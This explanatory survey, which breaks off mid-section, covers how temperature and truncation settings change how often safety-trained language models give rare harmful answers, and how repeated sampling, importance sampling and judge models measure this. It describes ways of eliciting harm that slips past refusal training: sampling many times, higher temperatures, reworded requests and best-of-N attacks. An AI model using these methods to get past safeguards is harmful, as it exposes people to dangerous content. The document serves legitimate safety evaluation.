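# How decoding settings affect rare harmful outputs from language models

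## How decoding works and what counts as a rare harmful output

A large language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Decoding turns those probabilities into an answer by picking one piece, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the longer text. Most systems pick partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with, for example, a violent crime, and the training usually works. How often it fails depends partly on the decoding procedure, which a system's operator can change quickly, without changing the model.

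### From scores to text

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. For each token the model computes a score, or logit, which can be any real number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets some probability, however unsuitable it may be. This small fact matters a good deal later on.

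After the decoder picks a token, the model computes new scores for the lengthened text, and this repeats until the decoder picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Any particular answer of a few hundred tokens is extremely improbable, and the chance of a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of a vast number of different harmful texts.

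Suppose someone sends a request the model should refuse, and only five tokens can begin the answer. Their scores, invented for this example, are 3.91, 3.40, 2.71, 1.39 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1, which add up to 100, so they are also the approximate probabilities in percent. The table shows these probabilities and how several common settings change them. The three rightmost columns start from T = 1.

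| Opening token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 3.91 | 50 | 68.6 | 36.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 50.5 |
| Sorry | 3.40 | 30 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 37.5 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| No | 2.71 | 15 | 6.2 | 19.9 | 0 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| This | 1.39 | 4 | 0.4 | 10.3 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Sure | 0.00 | 1 | 0.03 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Sure" is the token to watch, but it is harmless by itself, and the model may still refuse after producing it. The model may also comply after opening its answer with "I".

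### The settings

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "I". Because it is deterministic, the same model and context will always give the same string, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Speech and Language Processing*. However, taking the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable text overall.

Temperature, written T, divides the scores before softmax:

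pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Below 1, the gaps between scores widen and the likely tokens gain probability, so at T = 0.5 "Sure" falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Above 1, the gaps shrink, and at T = 2 "Sure" rises to 5.1%. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature 0", although the formula would divide by zero at T = 0.

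Truncation sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before the draw. The usual motive has been quality. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that plain sampling from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, drifted into incoherence, and they blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, that together take up too much of the probability. Three truncation rules are common:

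- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token for which pᵢ ≥ p_base × p_max, where p_max is the probability of the top token and p_base is a number the user sets.

In each case the decoder then divides the surviving probabilities by their sum S, so that they add up to 1 again: pᵢ′ = pᵢ / S.

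In the example, top-k with k = 2 keeps "I" and "Sorry". Top-p with p = 0.9 adds a third token because the first two total only 80%. Min-p with p_base = 0.05 sets the cutoff at 2.5% (0.05 times 50%), which keeps "This" and removes "Sure". Rescaling then makes "This" very slightly more likely than it was before. Holtzman and colleagues warn that with large values of k, rescaling raises the chances of any unsuitable token that the rule lets through.

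Whether top-p keeps a token depends on the total probability of the tokens ranked above it, so it can discard a token with a probability of almost 1 − p. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns 0.96 to "is". With p at 0.95, top-p would discard every other continuation, including good ones such as "was". Min-p instead sets its cutoff in proportion to the top token's probability. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), who proposed it in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a p_base between 0.05 and 0.1 and apply the rule after temperature, so raising the temperature can lower the cutoff. In the example with "Sure", the top token has only 36.4% at T = 2, which lowers the cutoff to 1.8% and allows "Sure" to be sampled again. When the model is very confident, min-p is better than top-p at excluding unlikely tokens. In a sentence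 about rainbows from Nguyen and colleagues, the word "light" has 98.3% at T = 1 and 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p still admits "water" and several others.

Other decoding methods are more selective. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a fixed rule, such as a grammar or a list of banned words. Guided decoding shifts the probabilities using a second model, a reward or a classifier.

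### Safety training, refusals and judges

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a language model into three stages. The first teaches it to predict text and the second to follow instructions. In the third, people compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In their example, a user asks how to embezzle money. The model declines to help and notes that embezzling is a felony in the preferred answer, and starts to explain how in the rejected one. Safety training means changing a model's weights in this way to make harmful answers unlikely.

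Refusals, answers that decline the request, tend to open in a few stock ways ("I'm sorry", "I cannot help"). Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, can usually detect a refusal from the first few greedy tokens. They cite earlier work which found that safety training mostly shapes those first tokens. If so, whether the model refuses depends largely on a few early draws. However strong the training, softmax leaves the other openings with some probability, so under plain sampling a refusal is very likely but never certain.

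An answer that doesn't refuse can still be harmless, because it may be gibberish, evasive or too vague to be useful. Since experiments can involve thousands of answers per prompt, researchers mostly use a judge, which is a model or classifier that labels each answer as harmful, harmless or a refusal. Studies use different judges. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses one that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. Howard and colleagues use the majority vote of three judge models.

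Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and even a good judge can mislead when harmful outputs are rare. If a judge wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless answers, and only one answer in a million is harmful, then a million answers will yield about a thousand false alarms and one true one. Unless someone checks the flagged answers by other means, a very low measured rate may reflect the judge's errors more than the model's behavior.

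### Harm probability and harm rate

Harm probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful under stated decoding settings. For a prompt x it is

h(x) = Σ P(y | x) × J(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, P is the probability of an answer under those settings, and J is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Angell and colleagues call this quantity "query-risk", and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it "elicitation probability" (for any behaviour of interest, harmful or otherwise).

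Harm rate is the share of answers that a judge labels harmful over a whole set of prompts. With one draw per prompt, its expected value is the average of h(x) over the set. It therefore depends heavily on how the prompts were chosen, and is hard to interpret without knowing that. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured harm rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT traffic from March 2026, with another OpenAI model as the judge. They counted 15.9 cases of help with violent wrongdoing, 13.7 of disallowed violent content and 4.6 of extremism per 100,000 assistant turns. On a test set of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, the rate for violent content was 16.9%, more than a thousand times as high. The same kind of test showed no extremism, although real traffic contained some.

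Small probabilities matter because of volume. Take a million independent queries, each with a harm probability of one in a million. The expected number of harmful answers is 1,000,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 1. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

and the chance of two or more is about 26%. (A footnote in Angell and colleagues works with the same figures and equates the chance with the expected number, a shortcut that holds only while the expected number is far below 1.) Where harm probabilities differ from query to query, the chance of at least one harmful answer becomes 1 − Π(1 − h(xᵢ)), which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk.

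Deployed models answer billions of queries a day, but Jones and colleagues observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands. A harm rate of one in a million would mean about a thousand harmful answers per billion queries. Testing can easily miss failures this rare. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably not contain a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance that it would is under 10%. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model.

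### Unusual prompts and unlucky draws

Two services that each answer a million queries a day can have the same harm rate of one in a million for different reasons. In the first, every query has a 10⁻⁶ probability of a harmful answer. In the second, one query has a probability of 1 and the rest have 0. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day for both, but the first service has a 63% chance of producing at least one on a given day, while the second is certain to. If a user of the first service gets a harmful answer, asking again will almost certainly produce a harmless one. Asking again doesn't help in the second service, because the prompt is rare but its answer is always harmful.

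Some researchers isolate one source of rarity, either the input or random sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, run small models at temperature 0 on random inputs and estimate how often a given token is the output, for tokens that appear on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. Greedy decoding removes the randomness from sampling, so all the rarity comes from the input. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also decode greedily. They look for extremely long or repetitive output, which is costly but not harmful in the sense used here. Angell and colleagues instead hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often sampling produces a bad output.

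In ordinary use the two sources mix, and the prompt can greatly change the probability of harm. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model that would answer them. For one request to Phi-4, a small open model, the probability of a harmful output was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases.

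Changing the temperature or top-p changes h(x), the probability that prompt x gets a harmful answer, but doesn't directly change the mix of prompts. It can change the mix indirectly in long conversations, where earlier answers become part of later prompts. Greedy decoding removes chance from the choice of answer, so every h(x) becomes 0 or 1, and a prompt whose greedy answer is harmful gets that answer every time.

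An evaluation of a decoding setting should test whether it lowers the probability of harm on prompts where harm is possible, and whether it also lowers the harm rate over realistic traffic. It should also test whether the setting makes answers worse or less varied, or makes the system refuse harmless requests it would otherwise answer. Since nearly every deployed model has already gone through safety training, the evaluation should also check whether the setting removes any harm that the training left behind.

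## What temperature and truncation do to an unlikely harmful answer, in theory

Suppose a model can open its answer in only two ways, one leading to a refusal and the other to harmful compliance. Real models choose among thousands of openings, but two are enough to show that the same change in temperature or top-p can raise the chance of harm on one prompt and lower it on another.

### Temperature and the odds of complying

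Let q be the probability of complying at T = 1. The odds of complying are then q / (1 − q). If the two openings have scores u_c (comply) and u_r (refuse), the softmax denominators cancel and the odds equal exp(u_c − u_r). Temperature divides both scores by T, so

odds at temperature T = exp((u_c − u_r) / T) = (q / (1 − q))^(1/T)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, and a temperature of 2 takes their square root. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability. The same rule applies to the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities in a full vocabulary. In the five-token example above, "I" is 50 times as likely as "Sure" at T = 1, 2,500 times as likely at T = 0.5, and about 7 times as likely at T = 2.

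If a model complies with a harmful request with probability q = 0.001 at T = 1, the odds of complying are 1 to 999. The probability falls to about one in a million at T = 0.5 and rises to about 3% at T = 2.

Lowering the temperature makes refusal more likely only when the model was already more likely to refuse than comply. If safety training has mostly failed on a prompt and q = 0.6, the odds of compliance are 1.5. At T = 0.5 the odds rise to 2.25, a probability of 69%, while at T = 2 the probability falls to 55%. Under greedy decoding the model complies every time.

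What happens to the average depends on the mix of prompts:

| Prompts | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded prompt alone | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Weak prompt alone | 100% | 69% | 64% | 60% | 55% |
| 1 guarded to 1 weak | 50% | 35% | 32% | 30% | 29% |
| 99 guarded to 1 weak | 1% | 0.69% | 0.65% | 0.70% | 3.6% |
| 999 guarded to 1 weak | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.16% | 3.1% |

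With equal numbers of guarded and weak prompts, every cut in temperature raises the average harm rate. With 99 guarded prompts to each weak one, a moderate cut lowers the average slightly, but greedy decoding raises it above its level at temperature 1. For a small change around T = 1, the probability q that the model complies with a prompt changes in proportion to q(1 − q) × ln(q / (1 − q)), so it takes about 14 of the guarded prompts to offset one weak prompt. A harm rate that barely changes with temperature may therefore combine two large changes in opposite directions.

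### Three cases of top-p

If a response can open only by complying or refusing, top-p with p = 0.95 keeps the likelier opening, and keeps the other only if the likelier one has a probability below 95%. If complying has a probability of 0.1%, refusing has 99.9%, so top-p removes compliance and the model always refuses. If complying has 6%, refusing has 94%, so top-p keeps both openings and their probabilities don't change. If complying has 96%, top-p removes refusal, and the model always complies instead of refusing 4% of the time.

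With two openings, top-p 0.95 changes any probability of complying up to 5% to 0, changes any probability of 95% or more to 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. Because the deleted tokens never hold more than 5% of the probability, truncating a single step can't change the chance of complying by more than five percentage points, but that can be the entire probability of a rare harm. The average across prompts can again rise or fall, since the four points that top-p adds to one prompt at 96% offset the removal of 0.1 points from each of 40 prompts at 0.1%.

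Removing the second most likely token helps when the most likely one is right. In one of the GPT-2 tests in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, a list of countries and their capitals, top-p allowed only the correct capital. But changing the cutoff can't fix the 96% case. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a model gives a bad token more probability than a good one, any threshold that removes the bad token also removes the good one. The paper proposes a method that uses the structure of the model's output layer and can reject a token even when it is more probable than acceptable ones, but the method checks whether words are implausible, not whether they are harmful.

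### Reaching exactly zero

Top-p reduces the probability of the 0.1% opening to zero, which temperature alone can't do. Softmax gives every token some probability, and raising positive odds to the power 1/T keeps them positive. Lowering the guarded prompt's chance of compliance to one in a billion takes T = 1/3, and a billion such queries would still produce one expected compliance. Truncation overrides softmax by setting the token's probability to zero (in effect, setting its score to minus infinity), so the token is never sampled, however many people ask.

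Giving a token zero probability at one step does not rule out harm, though, because other tokens can also lead to a harmful answer. Suppose that "Sure" has a 1% probability of opening an answer, and that half the answers it opens are harmful, compared with one in a thousand of all other answers. The total probability of harm is then about 0.6%, with 0.5% from "Sure" and about 0.1% from the other openings. If truncation removes only "Sure" at the first step, the probability of harm falls to 0.1%. To reduce it to zero, truncation would have to remove at least one token from every possible harmful answer.

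### Risk that builds up over a long answer

An answer can also start harmlessly and turn harmful later. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 at each token, then over 200 tokens it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^200 ≈ 2%

and over 2,000 tokens it is 18%. Temperature acts at every one of these steps. Treating each as a two-way choice, T = 0.5 cuts the chance per token to about one in 100 million, or two in a million over 200 tokens. T = 2 raises it to about 1% per token, which comes to 86% over the whole answer.

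Top-p would remove a 1-in-10,000 turn toward a harmful answer at any step where the model is confident of the next word. But at many steps the model is less confident. After the single word "The", for example, top-p leaves GPT-2 more than ten thousand words to choose from, according to the desmoothing work, and a harmful turn is much more likely to survive at such a step.

The assumption of a constant, independent risk is crude. If safety training mostly shapes the first few tokens, the risk of complying differs between those tokens and later ones, and each token also changes the odds for the next. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes failures in long texts as an accumulation of small sampling errors, each of which takes the model further from the kind of text it can continue well. A turn towards harm may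 similarly make further harmful text more likely, in which case the first such turn matters much more than the formula implies. Turns from compliance to refusal seem to be uncommon. Of 8,512 greedy refusals that Howard and colleagues collected from seven models, only 31 opened as if complying and declined afterwards.

### Tempering tokens and tempering whole answers

The temperature setting rescales probabilities at every token, regardless of what the token leads to, so the odds rule does not apply to complete answers. T = 0.5 does not square the odds between a whole refusal and a whole harmful text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the belief that it does a common misconception and prove that it is false. To temper whole answers, one would raise the probability of each complete answer to a power α, then rescale once so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

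*Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi et al., 2026) gives an example with two-token answers made of a and b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the second token is a with probability 0.9, and after b, the two tokens are equally likely. The answers aa, ab, ba and bb therefore have probabilities 0.54, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.20. Squaring and rescaling these reduces the probability of an answer that begins with b from 40% to 21%. A temperature of 0.5 instead squares and rescales 0.6 and 0.4 at the first token, which reduces that probability to 31%.

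In general, the weight of an opening o is

- tempering tokens: P(o)^α, with α = 1/T
- tempering whole answers: P(o)^α × Σ P(z | o)^α, summed over every continuation z

When α is above 1, the extra sum equals 1 if the opening has only one possible continuation, and it shrinks as probability spreads over more continuations. Whole-answer tempering therefore favours openings whose later text is more predictable, a result that *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) states in more general form.

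Lowering the temperature and tempering whole answers can move the rate of harmful answers in opposite directions. Suppose the weak prompt's refusal is always the same sentence, while its 60% of compliance is divided evenly among 100 different texts. A temperature of 0.5 raises compliance to 69%, as before. Whole-answer tempering with α = 2 gives the refusal a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the harmful texts a combined weight of 100 × 0.006² = 0.0036, so compliance drops to about 2%. With a single memorised harmful text and 100 different refusals, compliance would rise to more than 99%. Refusals tend to be more uniform than harmful answers, which suggests that whole-answer tempering would often be safer, but Karan and Du, and Potraghloo and colleagues, developed and tested it for reasoning. It also takes a lot of computation, because nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers. Potraghloo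 and colleagues report an approximate version that needs sixteen candidates per question.

### Which comes first, temperature or truncation

Most systems use both temperature and truncation, and their order matters. Roush and colleagues report that three widely used programs for running models (Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first by default, and that a fourth, llama.cpp, truncates first.

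The order of temperature and truncation can determine whether a compliant opening remains possible. At T = 2 and top-p 0.95, truncating first removes a compliant opening with a 1% probability. Applying temperature first raises that probability to 9%, and top-p then keeps the opening. At low temperatures, truncating first can instead preserve the opening. With the same top-p, an opening with a 10% probability survives truncation at T = 1, and a temperature of 0.5 then reduces its probability to 1.2%. If temperature comes first, the probability falls to 1.2% before truncation, and top-p removes the opening.

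Suppose there are two possible openings, compliance and refusal. If temperature is applied first, top-p 0.95 deletes compliance when its odds at T = 1 are no more than (1/19)^T. This corresponds to a cutoff on its T = 1 probability of 18.7% when sampling at T = 0.5, 5% at T = 1 and 0.28% at T = 2. If truncation is applied first, the cutoff is 5% at every temperature. The same cutoffs apply to refusal, so with temperature first at T = 0.5, top-p deletes the refusal on any prompt where the T = 1 probability of compliance is above about 81%.

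The effect at high temperature is larger in a full vocabulary. When temperature was applied before truncation, Roush and colleagues found that the median number of tokens kept by top-p 0.9 grew from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. With min-p at 0.1, it grew from 1 to 14. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their ranking, as La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*. Order also doesn't matter for top-nσ, a newer rule that keeps tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest score. *Top-nσ* (2024) proves this by showing that temperature scales the distances and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens pass.

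### What two openings leave out

Harm is a property of a whole text, and an opening only makes it more or less likely. The two-opening model also treats refusing as one token, when a model can decline in many ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) points out that "computer" and "PC" can be equally good answers to a question but split the probability between them, so the most probable string may not express the most probable meaning. Suppose complying has one opening with 40% probability, and refusing has six with 10% each. The model refuses 60% of the time at T = 1, but it complies 73% of the time at T = 0.5 and always complies under greedy decoding.

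Safety training seems to reduce this danger by making refusals sound alike. On a set of 100 harmful requests, Howard and colleagues found that 87 of the 91 greedy refusals from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, began "I'm sorry, but I". Raising the temperature then mostly replaces one refusal with another. On harmful requests that this model refused under greedy decoding, the share of samples with standard refusal openings fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, but the share of coherent answers that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. If every prompt started at 4.3%, the two-opening formula would predict a rise to 17%. Some of the gap may come from differences between prompts and from the truncation that Howard and colleagues left on, but much of the probability that standard refusals lost clearly went to refusals with other openings.

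A high temperature can also make the answer incoherent. When Howard and colleagues sampled Llama-3.1-8B with top-p 0.9 as the only truncation, their detector flagged 70.5% of outputs as degenerate at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2. Such text is harmless even if it began as a harmful answer. Long answers should be affected most. If each token has a 1% chance of turning the text into nonsense, a 20-token refusal stays coherent 82% of the time and a 200-token set of instructions only 13%. The chance of a usable harmful answer may therefore rise with temperature at first and then fall sharply. Truncation rules that keep high-temperature text readable, such as min-p and top-nσ, can remove this accidental protection.

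### Why truncation exists

Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p in 2019, wanted GPT-2 to write long passages that resembled human ones. Always choosing likely tokens made it repeat itself, while plain sampling eventually chose tokens from the unreliable, low-probability tail. The arithmetic is the same as for harmful turns. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one token from it, and the model has trouble recovering from the odd context this creates. Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail but also reduces variety. Top-p removes the tail and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining tokens the same.

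*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* explains where the tail comes from. Training penalises a model by −log P for each word that actually occurs, and this penalty grows without limit as P approaches zero. The safe course is to put a little probability on everything. The paper therefore treats the model's distribution as a mixture,

P_model = λ × P_true + (1 − λ) × Q

where P_true is the distribution of real text, Q is close to uniform and λ is near 1. Truncation tries to undo the smoothing by recovering the set of words to which P_true gives any probability at all. Finlayson and colleagues later put a guarantee behind this. If the model never underestimates a true log-probability by more than δ, a threshold of at least 1 − exp(−δ) removes every token whose true probability is zero.

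Neither top-p nor desmoothing was designed to make a model refuse or to distinguish harmful continuations from harmless ones. "True" here means true to the text that people write, which includes instructions for committing crimes. A perfect desmoother could therefore keep every token of a fluent harmful sentence. η-sampling, which the desmoothing paper proposes as an improvement on top-p, never deletes a token above a small fixed probability. With that limit at 0.0009, one of the values the paper tests, η-sampling would keep the 0.1% harmful opening that top-p 0.95 deletes.

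According to the paper, little is known about which whole texts truncation rules out, and cutting unlikely words may stop models from discussing names and topics that are already rare.

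## Measuring rare harm by repeated sampling

A lower temperature or a top-p cutoff affects a harmful answer differently depending on how probable that answer was beforehand. The most direct way to measure that probability is to give a model the same prompt thousands of times and count how often the answer appears.

### Ten thousand answers to one request

Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. One request asks how to write an email that fools people into revealing their banking details. The researchers used plain wording, with none of the tricks people use to get around safety training. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at T = 1 from each model, or about 3 million samples per model, and a judge model scored them.

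| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Testing with greedy decoding would have found one request out of 313 that Olmo-3-7B answered harmfully, and five that Llama-3.1-8B did. The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples it had given them to more.

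The table compares one greedy answer per request with 10,000 answers sampled at T = 1, so it doesn't show that sampling is riskier for someone who asks once. If each of the roughly 230 requests on which Llama-3.1-8B eventually failed had a harm probability of 0.1%, the harm rate for a single answer at T = 1 would be about 0.07%, far below the greedy rate of 1.6%. The right-hand column gives a rough count of the requests whose harm probability is around one in 10,000 or higher. A request with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws, while a request at one in a million has a 1% chance.

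Even 10,000 samples give imprecise estimates of small probabilities. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the true probability could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%, at 95% confidence. If none are harmful, it could still be as high as about 0.03%. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers to 82% of the requests, but this shows only that the probability of a harmful answer to each is probably below 0.03%. A service that receives millions of such requests would need a much tighter bound.

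### Importance sampling

Most of the 10,000 answers are refusals, which provide little information about the harmful ones. Importance sampling, an old statistical method for rare events, draws answers from a second model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues use a deliberately less safe version of the model under test as the second model.

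Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the less safe model does. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw k answers from the less safe model.
2. Have the judge label each one, with J = 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight of P / Q, the ratio of its probabilities under the two models.
4. Add up the weights and divide by k.

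As a formula, the estimate of the harm probability is

ĥ(x) = (1/k) Σ [P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)] × J(x, yᵢ)

The correction works because an answer that the less safe model gives 1,000 times as often as the original model counts a thousandth as much. The estimate averages out to the true h(x) over many runs, provided the less safe model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose a model has only two harmful answers to some request. It gives answer A with probability 0.00008 and answer B with probability 0.00002, so h is 0.0001. The less safe model gives each of them 10% of the time. In 500 draws from that model, about 50 are A, with a weight of 0.0008 each, and about 50 are B, with a weight of 0.0002 each. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which equals h, with a typical error of about 11%. In 500 draws from the original model, there would be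 no harmful answer 95% of the time, and a single one would put the estimate at 0.002, twenty times too high. Direct sampling would need about 860,000 draws to match the precision of importance sampling.

The method works badly if the two models tend to give different harmful answers. Suppose the less safe model still gives B 10% of the time but gives A only once in 10,000 answers. About 95% of runs with 500 draws will then contain no A and give an estimate of h around 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. Nearly all the remaining runs will contain a single A, with a weight of 0.8, and give an estimate about 16 times the true value. The average over all runs is still correct, but almost any single run will be far off.

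The ideal second model would give only the original model's harmful answers, in their original proportions. Every draw would then have a weight of h, so one answer would be enough to measure h. Building this model would require already knowing the harmful answers and their probabilities, so Angell and colleagues instead use a tenth of the requests to choose the best of several candidates.

They report that importance sampling matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and that 500 draws can measure harm probabilities of around one in 10,000. The saving is much smaller than in the two-answer example, partly because real harmful answers are long and numerous. The weight of a 300-token answer is a product of 300 ratios, one per token, so it can vary enormously between answers.

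The comparison with direct sampling leaves out requests for which 10,000 direct draws produced no harmful answer, so it can't test the smallest estimates, such as one of five in a trillion for Phi-4. Angell and colleagues also checked the method by using it to pick the riskiest of 25 rewordings for each of 100 requests, then sampling 100 answers directly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with a harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the riskiest one. For Phi-4, it rose from 5% to 31%. The method can therefore be used to find dangerous wordings, even if the exact values of the smallest estimates are uncertain.

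### False alarms

All these figures count answers that a judge labelled harmful. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one answer in every 10,000. The chance that a request collects at least one false alarm over 10,000 draws is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

A perfectly safe model would then score almost the same as Qwen2.5-7B, at 63.9%.

Angell and colleagues report neither a false-positive rate for the judge nor a human review of the answers it flagged, but their results limit how high that rate could be. If all of Olmo-3-7B's failures were false alarms, and the judge erred equally often on every request, the rate would be about one in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. But the judge may err more often on Llama's answers, since models differ in how they refuse and how often they ramble.

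The two sampling methods mostly agree, which is also mild evidence that the judge isn't just flagging ordinary refusals at random. If it did so once in every 10,000 refusals, direct sampling would find "harm" on most requests, but 1,000 draws from a less safe model would usually contain no such error, so the two methods would often disagree. Their agreement doesn't rule out consistent mistakes. If the judge always flags a certain kind of vague, useless answer, the less safe model will probably produce more of those too, and both methods will count them as harm.

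Judges make far more errors on harder material. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests models with prompts altered to defeat their safety training, flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The benchmark's developers had tuned the judges to miss as few hazardous answers as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), human reviewers checked 6,642 answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged and found many of them harmless. Angell and colleagues use the same judge with a higher cutoff. Most of the reviewed answers also came from altered prompts, so neither study's error rates apply directly to plain requests, where most answers are short, obvious refusals.

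An experiment with unaltered requests gives a better idea of how much the judge matters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, asked Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. They used the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models at home, which is 0.8, along with top-p 0.9 and top-k 40. With one answer per request, all three of their automatic judging methods had found no harm at all. With 100 answers, the share of requests with at least one "harmful" answer was

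- 100% by keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase
- 80% by a trained classifier
- 50% by a language model that follows written scoring rules
- about 42% by an informal manual review.

Some of the flagged answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One person did the manual review without formal criteria, but mostly agreed with the language model's judgments. So a better judge more than halved the apparent harm, but a large part of it remained even though top-p and top-k were removing unlikely tokens at every step.

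Requiring several flagged answers before calling a request unsafe reduces false alarms. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, the chance of five or more false alarms in 10,000 draws is 0.4%, while a request with a true harm probability of 0.1% would still produce at least five flagged answers 97% of the time. However, the test misses most requests with a harm probability near one in 10,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers and scaling the results by the share of flagged answers that people confirm. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applied a correction of this kind. Some harm rates dropped significantly, but repeated sampling still found much more harm than single answers did, because most of the affected runs contained several harmful answers.

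### How risk grows with the number of draws

If a prompt has probability h of producing a harmful answer on each draw, the chance of at least one harmful answer in N independent draws is 1 − (1 − h)^N. If every prompt had the same h, the share of prompts that had never produced harm would shrink exponentially as N grew. In practice h varies widely between prompts, and the share shrinks much more slowly, because the prompts with high h produce harm early and the remaining ones hardly ever do.

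Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to h^(α−1) × (1 − h)^(β−1), and its mean is α / (α + β). A small α means that many prompts have a harm probability very close to zero. The share of prompts with no harmful answer after N draws is then approximately

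[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Only α determines how fast the share falls. With α = 1, ten times as many draws leave a tenth as many untouched prompts. With α = 0.3, they leave half.

The table gives the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer for three invented sets of prompts. All three have an average harm probability of 1%.

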